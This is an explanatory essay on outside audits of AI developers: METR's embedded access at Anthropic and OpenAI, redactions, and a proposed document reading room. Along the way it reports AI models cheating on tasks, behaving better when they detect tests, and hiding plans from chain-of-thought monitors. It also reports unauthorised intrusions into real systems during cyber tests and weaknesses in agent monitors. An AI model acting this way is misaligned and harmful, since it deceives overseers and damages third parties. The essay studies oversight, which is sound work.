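METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and each company then decided what private information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report covering all four. A week before publication, it sent the companies a draft to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

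None of the companies could block the public report. METR considered this a clear improvement, because some earlier agreements had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. But the companies could redact or anonymise any private information about themselves. They could also leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until they had approved the release of their information. A company could therefore have withdrawn after seeing an unwelcome draft without readers of the public report knowing.

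METR was open about how much it needed the companies' goodwill. It had a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It also dropped some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment, as most careful authors would. Leaving out the comparisons is a bigger loss, since a regulator with limited staff would want to know which company to look at first.

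In one of its shorter projects inside companies, METR spent three weeks at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. They found several. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This is a good argument for letting reviewers stay, because reviewers who leave after three weeks can't easily check the fixes.

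### Promises in September, terms in October

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks, and said Anthropic would adopt the proposal whether or not other developers did.

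Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised "employee-like access" the same month. Details had recently come out about an attack by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies privately wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies worried that the findings might reveal trade secrets and that evaluators might take what they had learned to a rival.

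The two sides were discussing precautions, including having company employees observe the embedded teams as they worked. Like a supervisor in a reading room, the employees would see what interested the reviewers.

Another rule would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time, which would make it harder for them to carry secrets between companies in their memory. But if the rule covered whole organisations and not just individuals, METR could not have evaluators embedded at both Anthropic and OpenAI at once, and it would be hard to compare the two companies.

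Reuters relied on anonymous sources and described negotiations that were changing quickly. On 15 October, two days after the report, Anthropic announced more generous terms than the report might have suggested. It gave six METR employees company hardware and workspace. They could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

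*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's conclusions. However, Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes. So the company can remove some of METR's reasons for concluding that a risk is high, but it can't stop METR from telling the public that the risk is high.

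Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a developer's systems and the developer's own. It also said evaluators should know how safety tests can go wrong and should own no shares in the company they evaluate. It has named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

A month before Anthropic announced the terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with close personal ties to a client would have to withdraw.

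Gyges also pointed out that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. This seems the most serious of these objections because it applies however honest and numerous the evaluators are. Amodei's comparison with banking fails here because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors when they ask awkward questions.

### OpenAI's approved contacts

On 16 November OpenAI announced that staff from four AI safety and research organisations would become "embedded assessors" with access to some internal models, training processes and employees. Some would study how the company prevents models from misbehaving, and others would study how it detects misbehaviour. The assessors may publish their findings after OpenAI has redacted confidential information.

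Researchers told NPR that this was much less than Altman had promised. Apollo Research, one of the four organisations, said that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's assessors can talk to. If anyone else contacts them, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's Slack, where employees message each other.

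Both restrictions matter. Employees can tell a reviewer what she has missed, as Von Arx pointed out. An engineer who thinks a colleague ran a safety test badly is probably one of the most useful people a reviewer could talk to, but the engineer may keep quiet if the company has to know about the conversation.

Internal messages are useful because staff wrote them for each other. Like the evidence logs in the Maxwell case, they date from before anyone was thinking about what a reviewer might find. But employees also use Slack to discuss their health, their pay and the company's commercial plans, so a developer can reasonably object to opening every channel. The developer could instead let assessors search only the channels on safety testing.

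OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list, and could get statements from the company about things they had learned informally. These options should help an assessor who already knows whom to ask, but they do much less for an employee who wants to raise a concern without a manager finding out.

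Employees also had a recent reason to be careful. On 9 October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. It said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

The three safety researchers OpenAI fired disputed the company's account. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, but either way, an employee who followed the dispute might hesitate before telling an assessor anything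 the company had not cleared.

Korbak later called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" and argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access, rather than being hired for a specific job. Korbak has an obvious grievance, but Von Arx and others made similar complaints. However, a reviewer hired to answer one question in three months may learn more than one with employee-level access and no plan. METR's study of research at Anthropic that autumn was a specific job of this kind.

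### How the terms compare with a reading room

| | Berlin's TTIP room | METR's six staff at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Offline screens; handwritten notes | Company hardware and workspace | Some internal models and tools |
| Talking to staff | Technical questions to ministry staff | About 15 interviews in the autumn study | Approved employees; others only with OpenAI's knowledge |
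| Internal messages and systems | None | Nearly the same systems as the company's own risk team | Some training processes; no Slack |
| Publication | Nothing about the contents | No company veto over conclusions; some redactions | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |

An embedded evaluator with a company computer can search, compare versions and recalculate, which most readers of the TTIP texts could not do. But the company administers that computer, so its technicians may be able to see which files she opens. The CIA's dispute with the Senate began with a similar arrangement. The precautions suggested for a reading room, such as an independent log-keeper, would be harder to apply to a computer connected to the company's systems.

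The bigger difference is when the redaction happens. In the CureVac case, members of the European Parliament read a contract that already lacked the price. An embedded evaluator reads the evidence first, and the company then cuts passages from her report. This is much better for her judgement, since she can take into account the evidence that is later cut. The public gains less, because it gets a better-informed opinion that it still can't check.

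### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

That autumn, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speedup matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. If this happens fast enough, a company may not have time to develop safeguards for each new model.

The study lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and needed the equivalent of two to three METR employees working full time, according to Bot Mutiny. Using the midpoint of that range and a 40-hour week, that is roughly 1,100 hours, a little more than the Study 329 team spent reading case report forms. The evaluators interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

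They also looked at employee surveys and performance data for unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). But their access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models was restricted. METR used its free model access from Anthropic mostly to analyse the data.

The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

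| Analysis | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty left after the analyst has chosen a method. The alternative analyses show how much the estimate depends on that choice. The lowest estimate among them, 1.1, would mean almost no acceleration.

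METR said the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The index is also limited because it covers tasks with clear answers, so its results may not reflect how well models do on messier work. Models also now score so high on many of the benchmarks that further improvement is hard to measure.

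METR therefore relied on more than the index. Brinsa notes that most staff on the project thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, Anthropic would have worked about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though some researchers saw "signs of life".

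Tadepalli (2026) soon raised a serious objection to the 80% figure in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, which is that researchers need computers to test their ideas. The paper models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work by AI and compute is the computing power used for research. In this model, doubling labour alone makes progress only 46% faster, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. A company whose researchers suddenly get a lot of help from AI therefore has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and Tadepalli thinks that accounting for this brings AI's share below half.

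One could reply that AI still deserves the credit if the company bought the extra computers because AI had made its researchers faster. But the distinction matters for policy, since Tadepalli's result favours rules that restrict computing power for research. An outsider can make this argument from the public text but would need Anthropic's internal figures to test it properly.

The study also showed how easily a company can withdraw voluntary access. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the study, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but Gyges had warned about this, and METR could do little except report it.

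METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer, and declined it. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

### What a reader can infer from a redaction notice

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, and METR could not overrule it. In return, METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether they mattered to its findings.

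The right to disclose redactions matters because, without it, readers can't tell whether a report that mentions none is complete or missing its most important pages. If readers know that the reviewer is free to disclose redactions and usually does, they can be somewhat reassured when a report doesn't mention any.

In the pilot with four companies, METR had used a looser rule for disclosing redactions. It mentioned them only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

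The November report had a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the hidden evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said that the table and its other notes covered every redaction important to its conclusions, but that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the hidden information.

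A reader can infer from this that the figure of 1.9 is only part of the basis for METR's judgement. Finding a mistake in the benchmark analysis would therefore weaken the judgement but not refute it, and checking the analysis and agreeing with it would not confirm the judgement.

Readers cannot tell from the notice whether the hidden evidence is reassuring or damning. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. Heavy redaction also does not prove that a company is unusually secretive. A developer that shows its reviewers very little will have very little to cut from their report, so ranking companies by how much they redact would penalize the ones that gave the most access.

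Readers depend on METR most when judging what will happen next. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but it could not publish the details or any forecasts for future models. The report still led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Readers could also draw at least one important inference from the published part alone. Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company meets when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and the speed-up is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

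In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public text that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR, but she had not taken part in the study or seen the unredacted version, so any careful reader could have made the same argument.

### The case for public evidence

Cotra argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders will have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they should be able to see the evidence and decide difficult scientific questions for themselves instead of relying on the evaluator's judgment.

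Cotra sees three benefits in publication. Developers can learn about each other's safety work, which is hard privately because sharing detailed information with a competitor raises social and legal problems. Scientists outside the companies can join the discussion, and although a catastrophe would harm them too, they gain much less from faster AI development. Publication also exposes evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the company.

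Cotra accepts that evidence can't be perfectly transparent. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it published an appendix on its methods but not the prompts or code it used. She still thought a careful reader could interpret the report about as well as she could.

METR was much further from this ideal at Anthropic, probably because of the subject. A rival can learn fairly little about how to train a better model from a description of how AI agents attacked another company's systems, but a great deal from a description of why research is speeding up. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reviewer needs to judge the risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

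Anthropic can also make a safety argument for secrecy. If AI is already advancing too fast, publishing the methods that speed it up would make the problem worse. The first benefit Cotra describes therefore has a drawback, because developers can use public reports to copy a rival's training methods as well as its monitoring systems.

But a company with purely commercial motives would say the same thing. According to Reuters, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking enormous stock market valuations, and a company in that position has good reason not to help its competitors. The safety argument also justifies keeping the evidence from other developers, but not from everyone. A second reviewer could read the hidden evidence and say whether METR had interpreted it fairly, which would address some of Cotra's concern without giving rivals anything they could use.

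### Anthropic's letters with a parliamentary committee

The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report and the basis for the redactions, in a letter from its chair, Liam Byrne, on 27 November.

On 4 December, Anthropic refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. Its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", which White called a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

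Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a copy "on a confidential basis" by Friday 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this did not rule out showing it confidentially to a parliamentary committee. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

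Byrne is right that Anthropic's stated reason is mainly an argument against publication. White does not explain in the letter why members of Parliament would pass training secrets to a rival laboratory. But Anthropic would still lose custody of a confidential copy.

A supervised reading would avoid that problem. Legislators in Washington and Brussels have read restricted documents on similar terms. Neither of the 4 December letters proposes supervised reading.

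The committee has a good reason to read the report. White mentions in the letter that Amodei had called that week for legislation including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Legislators need to know how to measure that speed before they can set a sensible limit, and the redacted evidence includes key intermediate measures that METR used.

In a reading room, members could see those measures, the estimates of algorithmic progress, and the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. They could judge whether METR had described the redactions fairly and whether each had a believable commercial reason. If METR's authors were available afterwards, members could ask which redacted facts had influenced them most.

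The committee could then tell the public whether it agreed with METR, without revealing any of the evidence. A joint statement by members of different parties would be especially useful, since the public now has only the word of METR and the company it assessed.

However, the unredacted report is METR's account of the evidence, not Anthropic's own records. The members could not rerun the benchmark analysis to see why the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. They also could not learn how Anthropic divides its computing power, because METR never finished that check. They would need help from a specialist who understands how companies train models. If Anthropic admitted only the members, as Berlin's TTIP room did, many would probably learn little more than they could from the public version.

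Members of Parliament could also remember a short secret, such as an estimate of algorithmic progress. But Anthropic already takes this risk with METR's staff, one of whom it tried to hire, and a member seems much less likely to later train models for a rival.

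## Which AI safety evidence can be judged by reading

Byrne's committee could judge METR's reasoning by reading the unredacted report, but not the benchmark scores behind that reasoning. Similarly, a careful reader can check only part of most AI safety evidence. Checking the rest requires a computer, answers from staff, or access to the model itself.

The table sorts the evidence by what a reviewer must do with it. The last column shows the estimated harm if a reader remembered one detail and passed it to a competitor or attacker.

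| Evidence | Is reading enough? | What else the reviewer needs | Harm from one remembered detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report and its redactions | For the argument, but not for the facts | The previous report; answers from staff | Low for most pages; high for training methods and compute figures |
| Board and decision records | Mostly | Interviews with people who disagreed | Moderate; release plans soon lose their value |
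| Incident reports | Mostly, if the incident is small | The transcripts behind the account | High until somebody fixes the flaw, then low |
| Staff surveys | Yes, with the questions and individual answers | A pencil | Low |
| Test results | For the method, but not for the scores | Raw scores and a spreadsheet; some tests rerun | Low for most scores; high for biology and for ways around safeguards |
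| Long agent transcripts | Only for a few dozen | Search software and a random sample | Usually low; high if they show a working attack |
| Training data | No | Search and counting | High for the mixture and the filters; low for a single text |
| The model itself | No | Tests on the model | High for its architecture; nobody can memorise the weights |

### Arguments and redactions

A risk report is mainly an argument, so an expert can find flaws in it by reading. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. One is that the company has considered enough of the ways such a model could cause harm. A reader can check this by trying to think of a way that is missing. Another is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, which reading cannot establish.

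METR read two earlier reports in this way. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had cited how easily Opus 4 could be tricked into breaking its rules as evidence that it could not carry out complicated plans. METR replied that a model's ability to resist such tricks has little to do with its ability to carry out complicated plans. It also noticed that Anthropic had not explained how complicated a plan a model would need to poison the training data of later models.

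In March 2026, METR found that the Opus 4.6 report omitted a condition that the 2025 report had included. The conclusion should hold only as long as no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale, because that developer might have weaker safeguards. A reader could have noticed the omission by comparing the two reports.

In its March review, METR marked where private answers from Anthropic had changed its mind. The review discussed 17 points of disagreement, including two that those answers had settled. The answers informed or changed five of the 17. None of those five was among the six points METR still rated as significant at the end. METR's most serious criticisms therefore came mainly from the text, public sources and its own tests.

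This somewhat understates what the exchange achieved. Anthropic also revised the report after seeing METR's first draft, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones.

A reading room also suits the review of redactions. METR asks how much the developer cut, whether the stated reasons are true, whether the cuts fairly balance the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affect any of METR's disagreements with the report. A reviewer with both the redacted and full versions can answer most of these questions by reading, though judging whether a passage would help a competitor takes some knowledge of how companies train models. In 2025 METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, which gave the public some assurance that the rest of the text was intact.

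### What questions to staff added

For the 2025 review, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that the company had not directly rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought. Monitors read that text for signs of bad intentions, and a model punished in training for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to cheat without writing the plan down.

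Anthropic first answered that such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

Rereading the text could not have exposed this mistake, because the people who answered the checklist apparently didn't know about it either. Anthropic's answers in March 2026 mostly reassured METR, but in this case asking a question made the evidence look worse. Reviewers in a reading room would miss errors of this kind if they had no right to ask questions.

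METR also wanted to check the company's answers against what employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack, and METR could contact them privately for one-to-one interviews. The employees were not supposed to have seen the company's answers beforehand. This is a good method, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, so the fact that it noticed no substantial inconsistencies is weak evidence.

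METR could not check some facts even by asking questions. Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much more "effective compute" it had used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic explained some of its calculation, but METR could not directly verify the figures. These estimates were the most important redacted content in the report. The only other redactions that mattered to METR's assessment of the claims were some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

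### Staff surveys

Anthropic relied on a staff survey to argue that Opus 4.6 could not do a researcher's job. It reported that none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR compared this with the system card, Anthropic's public description of the model and its tests. According to the card, three of the 16 had first said this was likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up with them.

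METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. METR could notice the problem because it had two documents to compare. The problem would have been much harder to spot in a reading room that banned outside papers, as the Justice Department's did for the Epstein files.

A reader with a calculator can also work out how little 16 answers prove. If 17% of all the staff believed the model could do the job, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that a random group of 16 would include none of them.

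Another survey, in the February 2026 risk report, was more problematic. In its May review of the section on automated research, METR said the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR probably needed the individual answers to notice this, but they would fit on a sheet of paper.

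Surveys are among the best material for a reading room because they are short, their flaws are often visible, and they contain few secrets. But they can be badly misleading on their own. Brinsa reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated a far lower speedup for the company as a whole.

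### When the text alone gives the wrong answer

METR concluded in May that the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. If METR had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the claim. It agreed because of evidence that was not in the report, namely its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports, since the model's release, that the model had automated research in any key field.

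In March, METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

Reviewers of an unreleased model would have no such record, and if the room held only documents, they could not run their own tests either. They could say that the developer had not shown the risk to be low, which is different from saying that it is high. Reviewers can more easily find a flaw in an argument by reading than establish that a model is safe, so a developer that offers only documents should expect more negative verdicts than its models' actual risks justify.

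The closest thing to a trial of a reading room for AI was METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered the August 2026 report. The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the text and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

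METR had the private text for the same report's section on automated research, along with extensive internal data from its study of acceleration at Anthropic. It could reach some of its findings from the text alone, such as the difference between Anthropic's public and private wording on the speed-up. Reaching the figure of 1.97 also required a calculation, which reviewers could do in a reading room with a spreadsheet.

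But METR also had to judge whether Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold, and it could use the internal data for that. The two reviews covered different sections, so comparing them does not show how much the extra access added.

| METR's review | Finding | How METR reached it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A model that is easy to trick may still be good at complex tasks | Reading |
| October 2025 | Training may have put pressure on the model's written reasoning | A question that made Anthropic look again |
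| March 2026 | Five of 16 employees had changed their survey answers | Reading, with the system card alongside |
| March 2026 | The scan of training tasks was less worrying than it had seemed | Questions |
| March 2026 | Opus 4.6 cheated in over 10% of runs on one set of tasks | METR's own tests |
| May 2026 | The survey was too weak to support the conclusion | Reading, plus METR's earlier research |
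| May 2026 | Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" | Probably the individual answers |
| November 2026 | One indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 | Calculation from the private text |
| November 2026 | Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold | The private text and internal data |

### Test results

A reader who knows the field can often tell from a description whether a test measures the right thing. METR expected that Opus 4.6 could recognise many of Anthropic's test scenarios as artificial. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, so METR gave the good results less weight. Someone would have to run more tests to find out how much this detection affected the results.

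METR could assess Opus 4.6 independently because it ran its own experiments. While measuring how long a task the models could complete, it caught Opus 4.5 cheating in five runs and Opus 4.6 in 19. METR warned that it had used different software and checks for the two models, so the comparison is rough. Still, the results were a reason to doubt that Anthropic's efforts to give Opus 4.6 an honest character had fully worked.

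A developer could easily let reviewers recalculate results, a step between reading the evidence and rerunning the tests. With the score for each question, a reviewer can check an average, work out the margin of error and see whether a few odd results explain the finding, but she cannot tell whether the developer recorded the scores correctly.

### Incident reports and transcripts

An incident is easier to judge when there is less evidence to review. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported on a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.

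Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined one of these transcripts in detail and then the other eight. Outsiders could do the same in a reading room. If a reviewer did not know which runs had gone wrong and picked ten of the 43 transcripts at random, the sample would include at least one of the nine about 93% of the time. AISI had also run the test and published an independent report, so readers did not have to rely only on the developer's account.

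Finding an incident that nobody has noticed is much harder. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had got into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed some transcripts in which the model had also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling files for METR's outside review, and found a fourth incident in them.

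Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious as the four. Reading just the flagged transcripts, at a minute each, would take one person about 77 years of full-time work.

A reviewer in a reading room can check how the developer ran a search of this size, though she can't repeat it by eye. She can ask which transcripts the developer left out, read the search terms, and look at a random sample of the transcripts that the first scan did not flag. She might also ask for a second search by another company's model. In March, METR recommended that Anthropic use several different models for important reviews, in case one missed something or colluded with the model it was checking.

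### Decision records, training data and the model

Board minutes and internal memos can show who made a decision, when, and what evidence they had. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. A reader of such records can check whether the tests came before the decision and whether anyone objected. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see governance records because a company's habits and procedures can create risks that tests of one model would miss.

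Minutes are unlikely to record what people were afraid to say. METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the 2025 report, and Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage. A reviewer can't confirm this answer from minutes, so employees also need a way to contact her privately.

Training data is too large for reviewers to read in full, but they can read a description of it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out three levels of detail. A developer could list only the topics it excluded. It could also estimate how much dangerous material got past its filters. Or it could disclose the proportions of the full data mixture, explain how it chose the data, and let evaluators search the data under controlled conditions.

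A reviewer of biological risk may often need only the second level, which would show whether the filters seemed to work without revealing how the whole dataset was put together.

No document can replace the model in a test. A developer that wants to keep the weights secret can let evaluators run tests remotely or on sealed hardware.

### Where a reading room falls on two scales

Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model and information about it into three access levels.

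- AL1 gives black-box access, which means that evaluators can send the model questions and see its answers, with minimal information. It may suit a minor update.
- AL2 gives grey-box access and substantial information. Evaluators get a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and can train it further on their own data. This may suit a model that is much more capable than the last.
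- AL3 gives white-box access and comprehensive information. Evaluators can see and change the model's internal states, and can read full internal test reports.

Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define that term precisely. Charnock and colleagues think their access levels match the code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes.

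A reading room does not reach even AL1, because visitors cannot query the model. The information it provides could still be as good as at AL3. Charnock and colleagues mention on-site document rooms as one way to protect sensitive information during an evaluation, so they treat a room as a supplement to testing.

Reading a risk report takes less time than designing and debugging a test. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 got only a week.

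Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they can give rather than by how much access the auditor had. Their lowest assurance level, AAL-1, is the best of current practice. Auditors at that level rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, requires more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any deception serious enough to matter.

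A reading room that holds only a risk report probably falls short of AAL-1, because the best current reviews combine documents with tests. It could contribute to AAL-2 if it also held decision records and reviewers could interview staff in private. It could never provide AAL-4 on its own, because a developer trying to deceive reviewers could write false documents.

### Smaller claims for evidence that nobody can check

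In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose that a developer adjust what it claims if some evidence has to stay secret. NeurIPS is a leading machine learning conference. They complain that the most important claims about AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. A paper on image recognition may come with its code and data, while a company that says its model can't help build a weapon may publish only a summary.

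Vishwarupe and colleagues would sort claims into three tiers. In the first, authors publish everything needed to repeat the test and can make the claim at full strength. In the second, the material is dangerous to publish, so a confidential panel examines it, and authors can make a strong but qualified claim. In the third, not even a panel can see the evidence, so authors may mention the result as background but not use it to argue that a model is safe to release. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling" the claim.

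The second tier resembles a reading room, since panel members work in a secure environment, keep no copies and leave a log of what they opened. But they would see much more than a risk report. In an invented example about weapons, they get access to the model, every test question, the scoring rules and the score on each question. They then publish three caveats, including that the AI that marked the answers disagreed with most human markers about 8% of the time. A reader with only a summary of the test could not have discovered this. Judging by this example, many of the risk report's claims would probably stay in the third tier if a reading room held only that report.

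Developers might respond by publishing their claims somewhere other than NeurIPS. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their best work there because peer review makes it more credible, and that a company's refusal to show evidence even to a panel is informative.

A more basic difficulty is that a claim can be true even if nobody outside the developer can check it. A developer deciding whether to release a model would be foolish to ignore good evidence because it is secret. But the rule seems right for what the developer tells other people. The developer could say that its own tests found no sign of the model hiding its goals, and that outsiders have read about the tests but not repeated them, instead of saying that the model is very unlikely to hide its goals.

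### Two weeks with a 100-page report

Suppose a developer opens a reading room for ten working days for outsiders to judge an unredacted 100-page risk report. One reading would take just under four hours at the pace of the Study 329 reader, or about two six-hour days at a third of that pace. The slower reading would leave eight days for checking.

Two reviewers would work full time for a combined 120 hours. They should come from different organisations, and one should have a record of criticising the developer. A biologist would join them for two days and see only the pages on biological weapons. An audit firm would supply the supervisor. The supervisor would also run the computer and keep the log, so that the developer could not see what the reviewers searched for. One of the developer's engineers would be on call to explain terms and pass on questions.

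1. Before the room opens, the developer completes a checklist like METR's, asks for volunteers to interview, and gives the supervisor the report, its hash and a log of every safety test.
2. On days 1 and 2, each reviewer reads the report alone and writes a verdict on every main claim.
3. On day 3, they compare verdicts, record how often they agreed and send a first set of questions.
4. On days 4 and 5, they redo the important calculations and compare the text with the previous report. The biologist visits.
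5. On days 6 and 7, they send their remaining questions and interview five employees who have not seen the company's answers. No manager is present.
6. On day 8, they finish reading a random sample of transcripts and go through the last answers.
7. On day 9, they draft their findings. The developer can correct facts and point out secrets, but cannot change a conclusion.
8. On day 10, they reread any passage in dispute and sign a closing statement.

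The computer would have two screens, a searchable copy of the report, and spreadsheet and statistics software, but no network connection. It could also run an open-weight AI model from another company to help search the transcripts. Reviewers could bring paper copies of published documents, including the system card.

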